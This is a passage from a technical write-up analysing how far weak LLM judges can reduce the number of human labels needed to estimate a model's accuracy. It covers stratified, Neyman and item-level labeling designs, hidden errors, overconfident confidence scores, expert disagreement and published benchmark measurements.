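| Design | Assumption it drops | Limit on τ with a weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas, strata by judge score | Independent draws, since the number of labels in each stratum is fixed | 2b |
| Proportional quotas, strata by topic | The same, and the estimate now uses the question's content | 2b, unless topic and judge together break the weak-judge condition |
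| Neyman quotas | Equal labeling chances | b/(1 − b) |
| Item-level active labeling | Equal labeling chances, and non-adaptive draws if the rule changes as labels arrive | b/(1 − b) |

Under **proportional quotas**, every answer still has the same chance of getting a label. The variance is the average label variance within strata, divided by n. This average is at least E[η(1 − η)], the variance left when each answer keeps its own η, because differences in η within a stratum can only add variance. The short proof of the uniform limit therefore applies unchanged, and τ is at most 2b.

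Proportional strata can still help. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) prove that proportional strata never do worse in large samples than unstratified prediction-powered inference with the same weight λ. The two methods perform equally only if the average label and the average judge score are each the same across all strata. But with a weak judge, this improvement occurs below 2b.

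Topics can raise the limit if they combine well with the verdict. In the earlier history-and-chemistry variant of the running case, verdict and topic together determine the label of every failed answer. The weak-judge condition therefore no longer holds, and proportional quotas give a τ of 2.2. Neyman quotas raise it to 2.9 by assigning all the labels to passed answers, the only ones still uncertain.

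Neyman quotas move labels between strata, which can save many labels even if the judge is useless within each stratum. Suppose the model answers 8,000 arithmetic questions, all correctly, and 2,000 chemistry questions, half of them correctly, while the judge passes everything. Within each topic, the judge's agreement rate equals the model's accuracy and its verdicts carry no information. But the topic identifies the questions where errors occur, as the strict judge's flag did. Proportional quotas give a τ of 1.8, and sending every label to chemistry gives 9.

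This matters for a check by Dorner and colleagues, who measured how many labels the judge could save within each subject of a knowledge test. They compared this with ordinary stratified sampling to separate the judge's contribution from that of the strata. Even if the judge saves few labels within every subject, moving labels between subjects could therefore still save many.

Fisch and colleagues derive the best quotas for when evaluators also correct the judge within each stratum. Each quota is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of (label − λ × judge score). In their simulations of two equal strata, stratifying gained nothing when the judge behaved the same way in both, but it helped substantially when the judge's bias differed between them. Uneven quotas added a further gain when the judge's noise differed between strata, as the 1 + CV² formula implies.

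Item-level active labeling gives each answer its own probability of being labeled, so grouping doesn't hide differences in spread. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the ideal rule as making that probability proportional to the square root of the item's contribution to the variance. This is Neyman's rule with one answer per stratum, and it has the same ceiling.

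Item-level labeling depends more on the predictions used in the estimate than stratified labeling does. If evaluators in the running case use the raw 0/1 verdicts at full weight (λ = 1), even the best possible labeling chances give a τ of 0.92, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Replacing each verdict with η raises τ to 1.28. Stratifying makes this correction automatically, because the estimate uses the average label in each stratum instead of the judge's own number.

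Neyman's rule is also best only for minimizing variance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that proportional quotas are best when the goal is a guaranteed error bound that assumes nothing about the spread in each stratum. Such a bound has to treat all the spreads alike, so the quotas can depend only on the strata's sizes. *Optimal Labelling Designs* finds that when evaluators decide on a model update while labels are still arriving, Neyman's rule can give too few labels to the prompts that matter most for the decision.

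### Known spreads, large pools and chances below 1

Real evaluators will fall short of these figures for several reasons, the most basic being that they do not know σ. Angelopoulos and colleagues call their best rules "oracle" policies because they depend on facts about the data that nobody knows in advance.

One way to estimate each stratum's standard deviation is to use the judge's confidence scores, as Fisch and colleagues do. Their confidence intervals stay valid in large samples even if those scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores make the final estimate less precise but do not bias it.

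Another source is a pilot sample of human labels, but small pilots are risky. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman quotas less efficient than a balanced split. It also cites a precaution from Sukhatme and Tang (1975), which is to use the pilot to choose between estimated Neyman quotas and proportional ones. The OPAL paper instead forces the labeling chance to vary smoothly, so that noise in the estimated uncertainty doesn't make it erratic.

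A pilot also uses part of the label budget. With the strict judge and 400 labels, suppose the evaluators use the first 100 for a uniform pilot and the other 300 for flagged answers. About 20 of the pilot labels go to flagged answers. τ is 7.2 if the final estimate reuses those 20 labels and 6.8 if it discards them, compared with 9 when σ is known from the start. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) gives a method that keeps the early labels. The experts work in several waves, the evaluators update the labeling rule after each one, and an answer skipped in an early wave can still get a label later.

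Their theory requires every answer's chance of being labeled to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which rules out the pure form of the strict judge's design, where passed answers are never labeled. Labeling some passed answers is sensible anyway, because hidden errors among them would otherwise go uncorrected. If the judge really is strict, reserving a tenth of the labels for passed answers only lowers τ from 9 to 8.1.

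The formulas also assume a very large pool. Keeping the term that a large pool removes gives

τ = b(1 − b) / { (E[σ])² + f × Var(η) },

where f is the share of the pool that gets a label. This correction hardly matters when savings are small. For the running case, labeling 400 of 10,000 answers gives 1.27 instead of 1.28. For the strict judge it lowers τ from 9 to 7.8, because (E[σ])² is so small that the second term is no longer negligible. Matching 1,000 plain labels takes about 116 labels with a pool of 10,000, and not 111.

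Labeling probabilities also cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and a strict judge flags only 200 of its 10,000 answers. A budget of 400 labels covers every flagged answer, and the other 200 labels are of no use. The ceiling in the table is 99, but τ can't be more than 25 here, because labeling all 10,000 answers would make the variance only 25 times smaller than 400 plain labels would, at least when the target is the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions. When the cap applies to only some answers, the best rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues always labels answers above an uncertainty threshold and applies the square-root rule to the rest. They find the threshold by trying a range of values, since no formula gives it directly.

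Finally, τ counts only human labels, but a large pool of verdicts also costs money. If one verdict costs a hundredth of an expert label, 10,000 verdicts cost as much as 100 labels. The strict judge's design then costs as much as about 216 labels instead of 1,000, so it saves 78% of the money, compared with 88% of the labels.

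## What the judge's uncertainty must reveal for larger savings

Uneven labeling multiplies the savings factor by 1 + CV², where CV measures how much the item spread σ varies from answer to answer. To save more than half the labels, a judge therefore needs

CV² > 2/τ(uniform) − 1.

The less a judge helps under uniform labeling, the more its spreads have to vary. The last column of the table shows one way to meet this requirement, in which a share z of the answers in the pool has no spread and the rest all have the same spread. In that case, 1 + CV² equals 1/(1 − z).

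| τ, uniform | CV² needed to pass 2 | Share of answers with no spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| 1.50 | 0.33 | 25% |

In the running case with confidence scores, the judge has a CV² of 0.30 but needs about 0.5. Its group of 5,000 confident passes is large enough, but the 100 errors among them keep τ at 1.72.

### Ranking answers by difficulty is not enough

Suppose a judge can certify a share z of all answers as right, without ever making a mistake, and knows nothing about the rest. The remaining answers then contain all of the model's errors, the average spread is √((1 − b)(b − z)), and Neyman's rule gives

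τ = b/(b − z).

The share of labels saved is z/b, the fraction of the model's right answers that the judge certifies. To save more than half the labels, the judge has to certify more than half of the right answers. If a model gives 10,000 answers with 90% accuracy, that is more than 4,500 of its 9,000 right answers.

The weak-judge condition caps z at 2b − 1. At 90% accuracy the cap is 8,000 answers, well above the requirement. At 60% it is 2,000 answers, fewer than the 3,000 the judge would need. The cap equals the requirement at an accuracy of two thirds, where the ceiling b/(1 − b) also reaches 2.

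A judge that only ranks answers by difficulty does much worse. Suppose it sorts the answers of a 90% accurate model into five equal groups, with error rates of 2%, 5%, 8%, 13% and 22%. The spreads run only from 0.14 to 0.41, CV² is 0.12, and the best uneven labeling gives a τ of 1.18, which saves 15% of the labels. This judge would still look very informative on a chart of confidence against accuracy, because the hardest group has eleven times as many errors as the easiest.

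Kim reaches a similar conclusion for ratings in general. Stratified labeling saves the most labels when the judge predicts human ratings far better in some strata than in others, and when the stratum it predicts best makes up a large share of the items.

Such groups exist in real data. Liu and colleagues studied AttributedQA, a dataset in which people judged whether the evidence cited by a question-answering system supports its answer. They sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten groups by an automatic score. For one system, the human labels did not vary within the five lowest-scoring groups. Quotas based on the score's uncertainty moved labels out of those groups, and the estimate's squared error was 49.5% lower than with proportional quotas.

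### A few hidden errors undo most of the gain

The strict judge reaches a τ of 9 because none of the answers it passes is wrong. Suppose instead that a few of the answers it passes are hidden errors. It still passes 80% of answers and flags 20%, and half of the flagged answers are right. The table assumes that the evaluators know the error rates and choose the best quotas.

| Passed answers that are wrong | b | τ, uniform | τ, best uneven | Labels spent on passed answers |
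|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 1.80 | 9.00 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 89.9% | 1.78 | 5.77 | 20% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 1.66 | 2.99 | 44% |
| 3% | 87.6% | 1.48 | 1.94 | 58% |
| 5% | 86.0% | 1.37 | 1.60 | 64% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 1.21 | 1.28 | 71% |

One hidden error per hundred passed answers cuts the savings factor τ by two thirds, and τ drops below 2 when the hidden-error rate reaches about 2.8%. Uniform labeling is much less sensitive to these errors, since its τ falls by only 8% at the 1% rate.

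The difference arises because a label with a small error rate e has a variance of about e, and so a spread of about √e. An error rate of 1% gives a spread of 0.10, a fifth of the largest possible value. Passed answers also outnumber flagged ones four to one, so they contribute 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 to the average spread, while flagged answers contribute 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Halving the spread of the passed group requires removing three quarters of its errors.

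This also means that confirming a group is clean takes many labels. If experts check passed answers at random and find no errors, they need about 300 checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 106 for a rate below 2.8%. The strict judge's design used only 111 labels to match 1,000 plain ones. The estimate is unbiased without this check, as long as every answer has some chance of being labeled, but evaluators who want to rely on very few labels need some way to know that hidden errors are rare.

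A pilot sample can miss wrong answers that the judge passed. If 3% of passed answers are wrong, a pilot of 30 passed answers contains no errors 40% of the time. The estimated spread for that group is then zero, so Neyman's rule, applied literally, would assign it no more labels. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites a 2026 study by Morikawa and colleagues that reports severe failures of this kind when evaluators apply the rule directly to results from sparse pilots.

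### The cost of believing the wrong spreads

In practice evaluators label according to a guess at the spread. Call the guess g, and let each answer's chance of a label be proportional to it. The relative chance is then r = g/E[g], and putting this into E[σ²/r]/n gives a variance of

E[g] × E[σ²/g] / n.

If g equals σ, this is Neyman's result. If g is far too small on some answers, the second factor becomes very large. The next table covers the case with 3% hidden errors and a budget of 400 labels. The evaluators correctly believe that σ is 0.5 for flagged answers, but they may be wrong about σ for passed answers.

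| Believed σ, passed answers | Error rate this implies | Labels on passed answers | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 30 | 0.41 |
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 77 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 178 | 1.81 |
| 0.17 (true value) | 3% | 231 | 1.94 |
| 0.30 | 10% | 282 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 (uniform labeling) | 50% | 320 | 1.48 |

Moderate mistakes reduce the savings only slightly. Evaluators who believe the error rate is 1% when it is 3% lose 7% of the savings factor. Large mistakes do more harm when evaluators are overconfident, because the potential loss has no limit, whereas too much caution can at worst bring them back to uniform labeling, with a τ of 1.48. Evaluators who believe the spread is 0.01 need 2.4 times as many labels as if they had ignored the judge.

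Evaluators may also not notice when the overconfident design fails. Humans label 30 of the passed answers, and 40% of the time they find no errors. The evaluators then estimate the model's accuracy at about 90%, with an apparent standard error of about half a point. The true accuracy is 87.6%, and the design's real standard error is about 2.5 points.

The row with a τ of 1.00 also shows the result when evaluators know the 3% error rate exactly but label in proportion to the error rates, 0.03 and 0.5, which is the mistake described in the previous section. Zrnic and Candès derive an ideal rule that avoids this mistake by making the chance of a label proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. In practice, they recommend training a model to predict the size of the error, |label − prediction|. When labels and verdicts are 0 or 1, the average error size equals the error rate,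 so an accurate model would still send too few labels to the safest answers.

This overconfidence also occurs in real data. For another system in AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues found that the highest-scoring group had scores close to 1, although people accepted only 77% of its answers. The scores implied almost no spread in the human labels, but their standard deviation was 0.42. The quota for that group fell from 25 labels to five, and the squared error of the estimate rose by 71.7%.

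Artificially sharpening the judge's probabilities, so that 0.8 became 0.94, increased the squared error in 26 of 27 configurations. Softening them, so that 0.8 became 0.67, reduced it in 20. The formula predicts both effects for judges that are already somewhat overconfident.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show the same problem in survey research. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a predictive model whose uncertainty was unreliable because it was trained on little data. Active labeling was less precise than uniform labeling with the same predictions, because a few people had extreme selection probabilities. Li and colleagues warn that language models are often overconfident too, so labeling by a model's stated confidence can make some selection probabilities very small. The usual defense is to mix in uniform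 labeling. In the worst row of the table, an even mix would raise τ from 0.41 to 1.80.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the model

A judge is most likely to miss an error it would have made itself. The outclassed judge from the earlier sections is the extreme case. The questions have two options, the judge answers 80% of them correctly, and the model answers 90% correctly, including every question the judge gets right.

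Having experts label answers at different rates depending on the judge's verdict raises τ only from 1.01 to 1.125, because the experts can skip only the 1,000 correct answers that the judge marks wrong.

In effect this judge certifies those 1,000 answers as right, by failing them. The formula for certified answers therefore applies, with z equal to the difference between the two accuracies, and it reduces to

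τ = (model's accuracy) / (judge's accuracy).

A judge that beats guessing on two-option questions has an accuracy above one half, and the model's accuracy is at most 1, so τ stays below 2. In this arrangement, evaluators who use only the verdict to decide where to label can't save more than half the labels, however they distribute them. Uneven labeling raises the limit from the 1.125 that Dorner and colleagues proved for the same arrangement under uniform labeling.

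Confidence scores could help only if they separate the 1,000 shared mistakes from the 8,000 right answers that the judge also passes. To bring τ to 2, the judge would have to certify another 3,500 of its passes without error. This is hard because the judge reached the same wrong answers on its own and may give them confidence scores as high as those for its right answers.

Questions with more options, or open-ended ones, give the judge a better chance, since it can be wrong in a different way from the model and will then fail the model's wrong answer. Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but the judge passes only some of the model's 1,000 mistakes:

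| Model's mistakes that the judge passes | τ, best uneven labeling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.125 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.93 |
| 10% | 2.65 |
| 0% | 9.00 |

Labeling at different rates depending on the judge's verdict can save more than half the labels only if the judge catches more than four fifths of the model's mistakes. Catching half of them saves just 19%.

### When the human experts disagree

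The examples so far have assumed that any expert would give an answer the same label. People often disagree, particularly when they say which of two responses they prefer. Dorner and colleagues treat the human score as random even when the question and the answer are fixed, so their bound already covers disagreement.

If each expert departs from the consensus at random on a share d of answers, the spread is at least √(d(1 − d)), even for an answer whose consensus label is certain. This minimum is 0.22 when d is 5% and 0.30 when d is 10%. For the strict judge, such disagreement lowers τ exactly as much as hidden errors at the same rate, from 9 to 1.60 when d is 5% and to 1.28 when d is 10%. Better judges can remove hidden errors but not this disagreement, because no judge can predict which expert will dissent on which answer.

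Expert disagreement also makes the spreads more even. Suppose a perfect judge knows the consensus label of every answer, and the model is right by consensus 90% of the time. If experts dissent on 10% of answers, they will mark 82% of them right. Every answer then has the same spread of 0.30, so CV is zero and uneven labeling saves no extra labels. τ is 1.64, so even this judge can save only 39% of the labels.

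For preference comparisons between two similar models, b is close to one half, and the same floor limits τ to about 0.25/(d(1 − d)). If experts dissent on 20% of comparisons, τ cannot exceed 1.56 with any judge. A τ above 2 requires dissent below about 15%. The limit is less strict if disagreement is concentrated on certain comparisons that the judge can identify, because the spreads then differ again.

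Collecting several votes per answer does not avoid the floor when each vote counts as one label. Averaging r votes per answer divides the variance from disagreement by r, but the same number of labels then covers only 1/r as many answers.

A single score may not show how much disagreement to expect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a comparison scored as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A judge that is certain of a tie predicts an average of ½, and so does a judge that considers a win and a loss equally likely and rules out a tie. The label's variance is 0 in the first case and ¼ in the second, so evaluators need the judge's full set of probabilities to choose good quotas.

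Their results on three preference datasets are consistent with this. Across eight configurations, switching from proportional to uncertainty-based quotas had effects ranging from a 7.1% reduction in squared error to a 3.9% increase. In the configuration with the largest reduction, even the best possible quotas, calculated from all the human labels, would have reduced the error by only 11.1%. They did not measure how much disagreement contributed to this pattern, which judges with little knowledge of the comparisons would also produce.

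### What "no more accurate" has to mean

The ceiling of b/(1 − b) depends on whether the weak-judge condition refers to the agreement rate of the judge's verdicts or to the judge's soft agreement after recalibration. These two versions of the condition can lead to opposite answers once the evaluators see the judge's confidence as well as its verdict.

In the running case, b is 80% and the judge's verdict is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 answers. Its agreement rate is therefore 80%, so its verdicts meet the weak-judge condition. Suppose that the judge also marks some verdicts as doubtful, that these include all 2,000 mistakes, and that mistakes are equally common among doubtful passes and doubtful fails.

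| Verdicts marked doubtful | Share of these that are wrong | Agreement rate | Soft agreement | τ, uniform | τ, best uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.60 | 4 |
| 2,500 | 80% | 80% | 92% | 4 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% | No limit | No limit |

When half of the doubtful verdicts are wrong, the judge is weak by both measures, and the savings equal the ceilings for uniform and uneven labeling. When 80% of them are wrong, the savings exceed both ceilings. In the last row, the judge marks all of its wrong verdicts as doubtful and no others. The evaluators can reverse those 2,000 verdicts and obtain every label without asking an expert, so only the size of the pool limits the precision of the estimate.

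The agreement rate does not reflect any of this because it ignores the doubt marks. But a judge whose doubtful verdicts are usually wrong is really a strong judge, because those verdicts can be reversed. In the middle row, reversing them would raise the judge's agreement rate from 80% to 95%. That judge also beats the two-fold bound under uniform labeling, so its large savings are weak evidence for the value of choosing which answers to label.

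In asking whether uneven labeling can beat the two-fold bound with a weak judge, "no more accurate" should therefore mean that soft agreement is at most b, where η accounts for everything the evaluators use (the verdict, the confidence and the topic). Under this definition, uneven labeling can beat the bound, by a factor of up to b/(1 − b) in total savings, but only for models that are right more than two thirds of the time. For models that are right less than half the time, soft agreement must be at most 1 − b and the ceiling is (1 − b)/b, so uneven labeling can beat the bound only if their accuracy is below one third. If only the raw verdict has to be weak, the possible savings have no limit, but for a reason that has little to do with weak judges.

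Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 0/1 labels and gave each item its own probability of a judge error. Uneven labeling gained nothing over uniform labeling when this probability was the same for every item, and it gained most when every probability was either 0 or 1. At that extreme, the probabilities identify exactly which items the judge gets wrong, as in the last row of the table. An evaluation can then cost as little as the judge's error rate times the cost of using human labels alone, even if the judge is too inaccurate to help under uniform labeling.

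On real data, they compare their policies with an "oracle" that uses the actual size of the gap between each label and the judge's score. The oracle often does much better, and they conclude that better uncertainty estimates are a promising direction. But for a 0/1 label, the judge's score and the size of the gap together determine the label, unless the score is exactly one half. The oracle's advantage therefore overstates the possible gain from better uncertainty estimates.

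## How much weak judges are measured to know about their own errors

A weak judge can save more than half the labels only if it is certain about a large group of answers and almost never wrong about them. When a test has a complete answer key, researchers can check how close real judges come to this by comparing every verdict with the true label. They can then calculate the possible savings without running any labeling method.

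### Judges from 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues made these calculations for models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their main test was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The judge answered every question itself and marked the evaluated model's answer correct if the two matched. For each pair of models, they used the correlation between verdict and label to calculate the highest possible τ under uniform labeling.

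τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4, with 84% accuracy, judged Llama 3 70B, with 79%. Many values were much lower. This agrees with the tighter limit of 2b for weak judges, which is 1.7 for a model with 85% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, τ stayed below 2 whenever a weaker model judged a stronger one. It also stayed below 2 when the strongest model in that test, Palmyra-X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

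The values came closest to 2 on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 each chose the better of two chatbot responses. Here b is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Dorner and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 85% between the judges and the experts. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge's errors fall equally on wins and losses, the correlation is 0.70 and τ is 1.96. Such a judge is not weak, because guessing would give only 50% agreement. Dorner and colleagues also dropped every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 called a tie. This probably raised τ, since ties are likely to be the hardest cases to predict. Evaluators can't drop all these comparisons before the experts label them, because they don't know which ones the experts will call ties.

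Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at least 4b(1 − b) × (2 × balanced agreement − 1)², and their measured values lay close to this minimum, so the formula may give a quick estimate of the savings. At a balanced agreement of 80%, the minimum τ is 1.56 for a model that is right half the time and 1.15 for a model that is right 90% of the time. A judge whose balanced agreement stays the same therefore tends to save fewer labels as the evaluated model's accuracy rises above 50%.

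### Probabilities instead of verdicts

To recover the confidence behind each verdict, Dorner and colleagues rescaled the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the four option letters so that they added up to 1. They then replaced each pass-or-fail verdict with the rescaled probability of the option the evaluated model had chosen.

τ rose for every evaluated model. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than this judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker. It went slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. The probabilities therefore contain some information about the judge's errors, but not enough to beat the two-fold bound on the strongest models.

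These figures are for uniform labeling and are compatible with a wide range of gains from uneven labeling. Suppose τ is 1.5 for a model with 84% accuracy. If every answer has the same spread, uneven labeling adds nothing. At the other extreme, the judge is certain and right on 64% of the answers, and each of the others has a 56% chance of being right. Uniform labeling still gives a τ of 1.5, but the best uneven labeling gives 4.1. Researchers need the judge's error rate at each level of confidence, especially the highest, to tell these cases apart.

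### The 57 subjects of MMLU

Dorner and colleagues also calculated τ separately for each MMLU subject, to see whether the judge was strong in any of them:

| Judge | Evaluated model | Subjects with τ above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 1 of 57 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4 is weaker than the models it judges. Most subjects in those rows had a higher τ than the test as a whole, but none reached 2. In the last two rows, the judge is stronger than the model it judges, and high values were still rare. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a few of the seven high values could be due to chance.

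The results provide little evidence about uneven labeling because they are grouped by subject, not by the judge's confidence, and each subject mixes high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts. A judge could be almost perfect on its most confident verdicts in every subject and still have no subject-level τ above 2.

The subject-level τ also measures only the correction within a subject, not the gain from moving labels between subjects. That gain may be modest. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in half the pool and 75% in the other half, and the judge is useless in both. Proportional quotas then give a τ of 1.09, and Neyman quotas give 1.20. The savings become large only if some subjects are nearly free of errors.

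### Wrong answers that newer judges pass

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a paper from October 2026, covers newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Eight models graded one another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and eight on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. This gave 56 judge–model pairs per test and about 470,000 verdicts in total. Each judge saw the question, the options and the model's chosen answer.

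The paper reports an efficiency ratio for each pair. It is the number of labels that a plain random sample needs, divided by the number needed for a correction of the Rogan–Gladen type under ideal conditions. With p as the share of right answers the judge passes and q as the share of wrong answers it fails, the ratio is

b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / [b√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − b)√(q(1 − q))]².

This is not τ, but it limits τ. For tuned prediction-powered inference with a very large pool,

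τ − 1 = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / [b·p(1 − p) + (1 − b)·q(1 − q)].

The numerators are the same. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the second denominator is at least as large as the first, and τ can't exceed 1 plus the efficiency ratio.

The ratio was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. In the other 106 cases, pass/fail verdicts therefore can't save more than half the labels under uniform labeling, whether the judge is weak or strong. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. For that pair, the agreement rate was 89% and τ is at most 2.45.

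The results with GPT-5.5 as the evaluated model are closer to a frontier evaluation. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the efficiency ratio was only 0.25, so τ is at most about 1.25. Together, the accuracy, agreement rate and efficiency ratio imply that Sonnet 5 passed between 50% and 85% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. The range can't be narrowed because the published figures are rounded.

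This agreement rate is higher than GPT-5.5's accuracy, but the soft agreement of the recalibrated verdicts is only about 0.73 to 0.75. Sonnet 5's verdicts therefore meet the weak-judge condition, and the ceiling for uneven labeling is 4.1. Allocating labels by the verdict alone would still raise τ by at most about 3%, because the passed answers contain too many mistakes.

GPT-5.5, a stronger judge, also accepted many wrong answers on MMMU-Pro. It passed 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an agreement rate of 70%. These rates imply that the models it graded were right about 41% of the time. Treating the figures as one large evaluation gives a τ of 1.24 under uniform labeling and 1.27 with the best uneven labeling. This case does not meet the weak-judge condition, so even a judge clearly better than the models it grades may save only about a fifth of the labels.

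### Are the mistakes shared?

Judges would pass far fewer wrong answers if their errors were unrelated to those of the model they grade. Sonnet 5 answered 87% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when it took the test itself. If it graded by comparing its own answers with GPT-5.5's, and the two models' errors were unrelated, it would pass at most 13% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, because it would have to get the same question wrong. The measured share is at least about four times as high.

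Shared mistakes are one explanation, since some questions are hard for both models and both tend to choose some of the same wrong options. But the judge saw GPT-5.5's answer before grading it, and may have accepted a wrong answer because it looked plausible. The models will also appear to share a mistake if the answer key is wrong and both are right. The pass rates alone can't separate these causes, though all of them produce hidden errors for an evaluator who trusts the key.

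An experiment by Dorner and colleagues gives separate evidence that real judges' errors depend on which model they are grading. They simulated a judge that picked the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong option otherwise. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors lowered every model's score in the same way. Llama 3 70B picked the correct answer 79% of the time, but as a judge it badly distorted the ranking of the ten leading models, which random errors at that rate would not have done.

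### Confidence and actual accuracy

Even if a judge passes many wrong answers, its confidence could still show which passes are safe to accept. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* measured the confidence that models state in their own answers. This differs from confidence in a verdict on another model's answer, but it is the relevant measure when a judge grades by answering the question itself.

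More confident answers were usually more accurate, but the stated confidence was often far too high. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro. Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, stated an average confidence 10 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was almost 60 points. Every model in that test was right at least 27% of the time, so the model with the largest gap must have stated an average confidence of about 87% or more while getting about 60% or more of the questions wrong.

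The paper also lets us estimate how much the spreads vary. It sorted GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers into bands of stated confidence, generally 20 points wide, and simulated thousands of samples of 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional quotas and 2.41 with Neyman quotas calculated from all the true labels. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.76 points.

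In savings factors, that is a τ of 1.26 for proportional quotas and 1.32 for Neyman quotas, so 1 + CV² is about 1.04, give or take 0.03 for rounding and simulation noise. Saving more than half the labels from a starting point of 1.26 would require a CV² of about 0.58, compared with the measured value of roughly 0.04.

This is direct evidence that confidence can be informative about accuracy and still give uneven labeling almost no advantage. However, the confidence is the evaluated model's, not a judge's, and only one model's results are this detailed. The top confidence band also runs from 80% to 100%, which is too wide to show whether GPT-5.5 is nearly always right at a stated confidence of 99%.

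In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into three equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence. In one task, they used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often Alpaca 7B, an older chat model, gave unsafe responses. When labels were scarce, their method's mean squared error was up to 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method.

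Confidence groups account for only part of this gain. The method also limits the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which adds a small bias but reduces variance. In addition, it gives more labels to the groups that look more uncertain. Limiting the error rates without the groups lowered the error by about 9%. The result suggests this judge's reliability varied with its confidence, but it doesn't provide a value for 1 + CV².

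### Recalibrated scores

Overconfidence alone doesn't destroy the information in a judge's scores, because recalibration can correct it. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) measured how much this kind of correction helps.

One study used small open models as judges on 14 sets of human ratings and compared each judge's probabilities with the actual distribution of the ratings. On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 0.83 for no overlap, Qwen2.5-7B had an average distance of 0.565. Dirichlet calibration, which learns to map the judge's probabilities to the human ratings, reduced the distance to 0.377.

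Lyu and colleagues' own method, *steering*, applies a small correction, learned from human ratings, to the model's internal activity while it computes a score. With steering, the average distance fell to 0.352.

On two of the datasets, they also used the scores to estimate an average human judgment with uniform labeling. In HelpSteer2 it was the share of ratings that called a response helpful, and in the code part of HelpSteer3 the share that preferred the second of two responses. The table gives the change in *effective sample size*, which equals τ − 1:

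| Scores from Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 code |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +2% | −40% |
| Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Steering | +38% | +39% |

The 40% loss arises because this estimator multiplies the scores by a weight but does not subtract the average gap between label and score, so it does not contradict the rule that a tuned judge never makes the estimate less precise. If half of all labels are 1, then with this estimator a judge that scores every answer 0 would halve the effective sample size, and one that scores every answer 0.5 would leave it unchanged, although neither provides any information. The loss is therefore mainly a result of badly scaled raw scores, and an estimate from strata would avoid it.

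Dirichlet calibration uses only the judge's probabilities, so its gains show that those probabilities were already informative. The additional gain from steering suggests that the model's internal activity contains information about human ratings that its stated probabilities leave out. Even so, the best τ is 1.39, which saves 28% of the labels, and adding an active labeling rule to the steered scores changed the effective sample size by only about 1%.

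These savings also don't count many of the human labels used. Lyu and colleagues used human ratings for 40% of the test items to tune the estimator, and ratings for 10% of the remaining items to compute the estimate. Tuning therefore used nearly seven labels for every label in the budget, and training the calibration and steering took additional labels.

Calibration itself may need fewer labels. On a dataset of sentiment ratings, Dirichlet calibration with 100 training items achieved 96% of the reduction in prediction error that it achieved with 1,000, although both versions also used a full validation set. But when a correction learned on one dataset was applied to another, it achieved on average only about 60% of the improvement that training on the new dataset did, so evaluators can't count on reusing an old calibration for a new task.

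Recalibration also makes some good scores worse. On the quarter of HelpSteer2 items where the raw judge had been most accurate, Lyu and colleagues found that every trained method worsened 71% to 84% of the scores. This is expected if the judge was equally confident on other items that it got wrong, because a correction that lowers confidence on those errors also lowers it on similar-looking correct scores. Uneven labeling needs a group of near-certain answers, so this matters more for it than the average improvement.

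## Replay experiments with active labeling methods

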